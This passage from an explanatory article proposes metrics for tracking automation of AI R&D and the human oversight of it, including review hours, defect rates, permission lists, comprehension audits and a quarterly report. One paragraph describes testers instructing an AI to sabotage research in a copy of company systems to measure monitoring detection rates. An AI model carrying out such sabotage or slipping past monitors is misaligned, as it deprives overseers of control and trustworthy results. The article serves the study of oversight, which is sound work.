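Someone would have to write the software and persuade staff to let it monitor their screens. Chan and colleagues consider this moderately feasible. They think competitors would learn little from the totals, though a detailed breakdown could reveal a company's priorities.

The record could also mislead. It would miss the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on her way home, and it couldn't show that an hour of reading logs tired her more than an hour of coding. The time spent on a task can also change because the company has changed its priorities. And METR found in its second trial that people who run several agents at once are hard to time. If a researcher has one agent's log open while she types instructions to another, the software needs a rule for dividing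 those minutes.

Fixed categories go out of date, too. A time diary could include an open category where staff describe, in their own words, work that nobody at the company did a year earlier. Each quarter, someone would sort the descriptions and turn the common ones into named categories. This idea is an inference from how the census adds new job titles, not a proposal from Chan and colleagues.

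### Defects that get past review

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track defects in what AI produces. Each company would randomly sample code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring training runs. For each item, it would record what kind of human review was done, how much AI helped with the review, and when any defects were found. It would publish the defect rate for each level of review.

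This could show which review work is worth doing. If code that people skim turns out to be as sound as code they study for an hour, the company can spend less time on review. But the data is harder to collect than the data for any other oversight metric Chan and colleagues recommend to companies. People and AI often write parts of the same output, so the company may need a system for labelling who wrote what. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. And a company may not want to publish evidence that its oversight is poor.

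The defect rate is misleading if people look harder for defects in some outputs than in others. Suppose 10 in every 100 outputs have a serious defect. Careful reviewers find 8 of them, but without review only 2 are discovered that quarter, because something breaks. The company would report a defect rate of 8% with review and 2% without it, which would wrongly suggest that review makes the work worse. To avoid this, a separate team could recheck random samples of reviewed and unreviewed outputs with equal care.

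In a narrower study of this kind, Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and estimated that automatic review by Claude would have stopped roughly one in three before release, according to The Decoder. The estimate is useful for judging what the tool can add, but the study covered only bugs that had caused incidents, so it can't show how common defects are or how many false alarms people would have had to check.

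### Headcount, spending and permissions

The remaining three metrics are easier to collect because companies already keep most of the records.

The first is the number of researchers on each team, their seniority, and how widely their performance varies. A fall in headcount could mean that AI is doing more of the work, and it would also leave fewer people to review that work. But headcount can rise during automation, because people become more valuable while some of the work still depends on them. Salary and performance data are sensitive, but outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn. The breakdown by team is more useful than the total for detecting new tasks. If the research teams stay the same size while the group that monitors agents grows from 5 people to 50, the company has taken on new work.

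The capital share is spending on computing power as a percentage of all spending on AI R&D. Accountants could calculate it at little cost, and reporting it would reveal little about particular techniques. But it can rise without any automation. If a company spends $200 million on staff and $800 million on computing, its capital share is 80%. Doubling the computing budget to train larger models would raise the share to 89%, even if nobody's job changed. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of computing use, which would separate the cost of running agents from the cost of training. Even then, the figures wouldn't show that a researcher had swapped ten hours of coding for ten hours of reading logs, because the wage bill would be the same.

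A permission list records what AI may do and what human approval it needs, for example to change live code or start a training run. Companies that use agents already have to make these decisions, so most of the extra work is writing them down and keeping the list current. A detailed list could reveal security weaknesses, but a summary would be less sensitive.

Each approval requirement creates work for someone, so the list shows where review ought to happen, but not how much takes place. Suppose a person must spend half an hour approving each large training run. If agents go from proposing 10 runs a week to 200, approvals will take 100 hours a week instead of 5, or people will approve runs without looking at them properly. The permission list would be the same in both cases.

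### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a company needs and what it achieves. They treat the capacity for oversight separately, because a company may have enough expert staff and good tools but still skip reviews to save time or money.

AI can widen or narrow the gap between the oversight that research needs and the oversight people can provide. Agents that produce more work or make more mistakes increase the need for oversight, while more reliable agents reduce it. Automation can give people more time and better tools for review, but people who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

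This makes a fall in review hours hard to interpret. Consider a team whose agents produce 1,000 outputs a month, 100 of them with serious faults. People spend 500 hours reviewing everything and catch 80 of the faults. A few months later they spend only 250 hours. There are at least three possible explanations:

| | Faulty outputs | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with 500 hours of review | 100 | 80 | 20 |
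| A new tool halves the time each review takes | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| People review only half the outputs | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| People review only half, but agents make fewer mistakes | 40 | 16 | 24 |

The second row shows the case of better tools, and the third shows neglect. In the last row, people do much less checking, but only slightly more faults get through. To tell the cases apart, the company needs an estimate of the faults it misses. Another of the 14 metrics could help provide one. Testers instruct an AI to sabotage research in a copy of the company's systems and count how often the oversight system catches it. This gives a detection rate for deliberate sabotage, but the rate for ordinary mistakes may be different.

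Some evidence suggests that human review is getting thinner. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code as output grew. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. Reviewers may be neglecting their work, but AI may also use more lines to do the same thing, or software may now catch problems that reviewers used to mention. Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

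They argue that none of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published shows whether staff understand what they are building. The figure for how often people intervene comes closest, but a researcher can keep sending an agent back to fix failures without understanding its code.

Their proposed remedy is a "comprehension audit". Independent auditors pick a piece of research, and the people responsible for it explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They don't have to explain a model's behavior better than the field in general understands it. If nobody can explain a key part of the work, the team must stop developing it until somebody can.

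A comprehension audit tests how well a team understands its code, so it could reveal neglect that a count of review hours would miss. But a team might understand its code well and still miss a bug, or fail the audit even though a tool had caught every fault. A company would therefore need to measure defect rates as well. Preparing for audits would also be a new task.

### Task lists with dates

Epoch AI intends its task list to change, and suggests adding missing tasks, sharpening the descriptions and rating the list again as AI improves. But if a company simply replaces its old list with a new one, nobody can tell whether its automated share changed because of AI or because of the new list.

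When price statisticians change the basket of goods they track, they measure the old and new baskets for the same period. A company could similarly date each version of its task list and rate the old and new versions for one overlapping quarter. Neither Epoch AI nor Chan and colleagues propose this overlap, so it too is an inference.

Suppose AI leads 90% of the work on the old list and 60% on the new list in the same quarter. If people lead all the added tasks, and the old tasks keep their relative weights, the added tasks make up a third of the work on the new list. The difference between the two percentages therefore measures how much work the old list missed.

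In the next quarter, AI's share on the new list rises to 70%. Multiplying the old 90% by 70 ÷ 60 would give an impossible 105%. It is better to link the shares that people lead, which were 10% on the old list and 40% on the new one, and have now fallen to 30%:

linked human share = 10% × (30 ÷ 40) = 7.5%.

The linked AI-led share is then 92.5%. It shows how automation has changed since the original list was made, but people still lead 30% of the current work. The company should publish both figures, because a linked series alone would hide the new work.

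### Counting everyone's hours

Review work can also move to people outside the research teams. For example, 100 researchers who each work 40 hours a week might spend 20% of their time on review, or 800 hours a week in total. If the company then sets up a 15-person monitoring team and the researchers' share falls to 10%, the researchers spend 400 hours a week on review and the monitoring team spends 600. Tracking only the researchers' time would show review falling by half, although the total has risen by a quarter.

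To avoid this error, a company would have to count hours across the whole organisation, including security staff, monitoring teams and contractors. Chan and colleagues' time metric covers only AI researchers, so the need for this wider count is an inference that goes beyond their work. The company could get total hours from payroll records and contractors' invoices, then use diaries from a sample of people to estimate how those hours split between tasks, without tracking everyone's screen.

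Total hours still don't show what the company got for them. To find out, it could follow a random sample of research projects from the first idea to an accepted result. Everyone who worked on a project, including people who read its logs or repaired its code, would record their time. The unit Bodkin and colleagues suggest for their audits is a piece of work that changes a company's products or beliefs, whether it took one code change or hundreds of agent runs. This unit would also suit measuring hours because it doesn't depend on how people and agents divide the work, though they don't propose that use.

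The sample has to include failed projects. Suppose a company starts 40 projects. People spend 60 hours on each of the 10 whose results it accepts, and 20 hours on each of the 30 it abandons. That is 1,200 hours in total, or 120 per accepted result. Counting only the successful projects would give 60. Including failures matters more as agents make projects easier to start, because people may spend much of their time working out which results to reject.

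Following projects is slow, and the early figures would overrepresent short projects because those finish first. Projects may also grow more ambitious. The time per result could stay at 120 hours while the results become much more valuable, so somebody would still have to compare the value of the results.

### A minimal quarterly report

A company could combine these measures into a report of seven lines. The last column of the table separates published proposals from inferences.

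| What the company would publish | What a forecaster could learn | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total human hours on AI R&D, including monitoring staff and contractors, with the part spent on review | Whether AI is saving human time or moving work to other people | Tracking researchers' time is a published proposal; covering everyone is an inference |
| AI-led share on the old and new task lists for the same quarter | How much of a change comes from AI and how much from the list | Task list published; overlap inferred |
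| The largest new tasks, with their hours and the date AI began to lead each one | How long new work stays with people | Tracking new tasks published; diary category and dates inferred |
| Defect rates by level of review, from a random recheck | Whether fewer review hours mean better tools or neglect | Defect rates published; equal recheck inferred |
| Human hours and weeks per accepted result, including abandoned projects | Whether research is getting faster, and whether people are delaying it | Inferred |
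| Spending on staff, on running agents, and on training and experiments | Whether the company is replacing labour or just buying more computing power | Published |
| Changes in what AI may do without approval | Where human review is about to disappear | Published |

The line on new tasks would be especially useful for long-term forecasts. Suppose new tasks equal to 5% of human hours appear every quarter, and people do each one for a year before AI takes it over. Once this settles into a steady pattern,

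share of human time on new tasks = share added each quarter × quarters before AI takes over.

New tasks would then fill 20% of people's time. If AI took over each task after one quarter, new tasks would fill only 5%, even though they were appearing just as fast. A shrinking delay before AI takes over new tasks would be evidence that they won't keep people in the research process for long.

Toner and colleagues list a similar indicator. They reason that if researchers keep having to take on new tasks that are hard to automate, people may continue to have a place in AI R&D. But in their summary of the indicators, they mark it as neither especially valuable nor especially easy to collect. Recording when AI takes over each new task would make the indicator more valuable, because tasks that people do for only a few months are weak evidence of a lasting human role.

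### Would companies do it, and could anyone trust it?

The report doesn't have to take much of researchers' time. If 200 people spent ten minutes a day on a diary for one week each quarter, they would use about 167 hours a quarter, or less than 0.2% of their working time. If the share of time they spent on review varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average would be accurate to within about 2 points, which is enough to detect a large shift. Tracking defects and projects would take more effort, but a company could start with small samples. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside organisations develop the surveys and time-tracking software, so each company wouldn't have to build its own.

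Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. Some of the proposed lines could help competitors, which was the reason Anthropic gave for redacting much of METR's evidence. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which companies give the government detailed figures and the public more general ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some sensitive metrics in confidence and perhaps publish industry totals. But the totals would need to cover several companies, because if only two took part, each could subtract its own figures to find the other's.

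A company could also say where redactions mattered, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic, so readers would at least know when an important line was missing.

Companies might not publish such a report voluntarily. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. In a comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR also asked for measurement of how far leading US developers had automated their R&D. But some participants with government experience in Toner and colleagues' workshop valued the information companies already shared informally. A strict legal duty to report could give company lawyers more control over what companies share, and a law that named particular metrics might keep requiring them after they stopped being useful.

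Staff and companies could also manipulate the figures. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) describes the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who know how they are assessed start to optimise for the measure instead of its purpose. If managers praised careful review, staff might record more of it. Companies could understate their automation to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to attract investors.

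Keeping diaries out of performance reviews would remove one reason to distort them. Independent evaluators could compare a sample of diaries with agent logs, and Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal data would make this easier. Publishing the measures together would also help, because a company that reduces its hours per result by cutting review may see more defects in the random recheck. But none of this would stop a determined company from calling its reviewers something else and leaving them out of the total.

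Bodkin and colleagues object instead that nobody has said what value of these metrics should make a company stop. This matters more to a regulator than to a forecaster. A regulator could limit the number of defects that get past review, for example, but companies would then have a stronger reason to manipulate that figure.

Finally, any task list will be somewhat out of date by the time a company publishes it. Dated versions and an open category show how large the delay is, so a forecaster can allow for it. These methods work less well for tasks that only agents do, because no person would enter those tasks in a diary. Epoch AI suggests sorting records of AI use by type of work, and a company could add an open category there too. If most of the agents' activity began to fall into that category, a list based on human research would no longer describe how the company develops AI.
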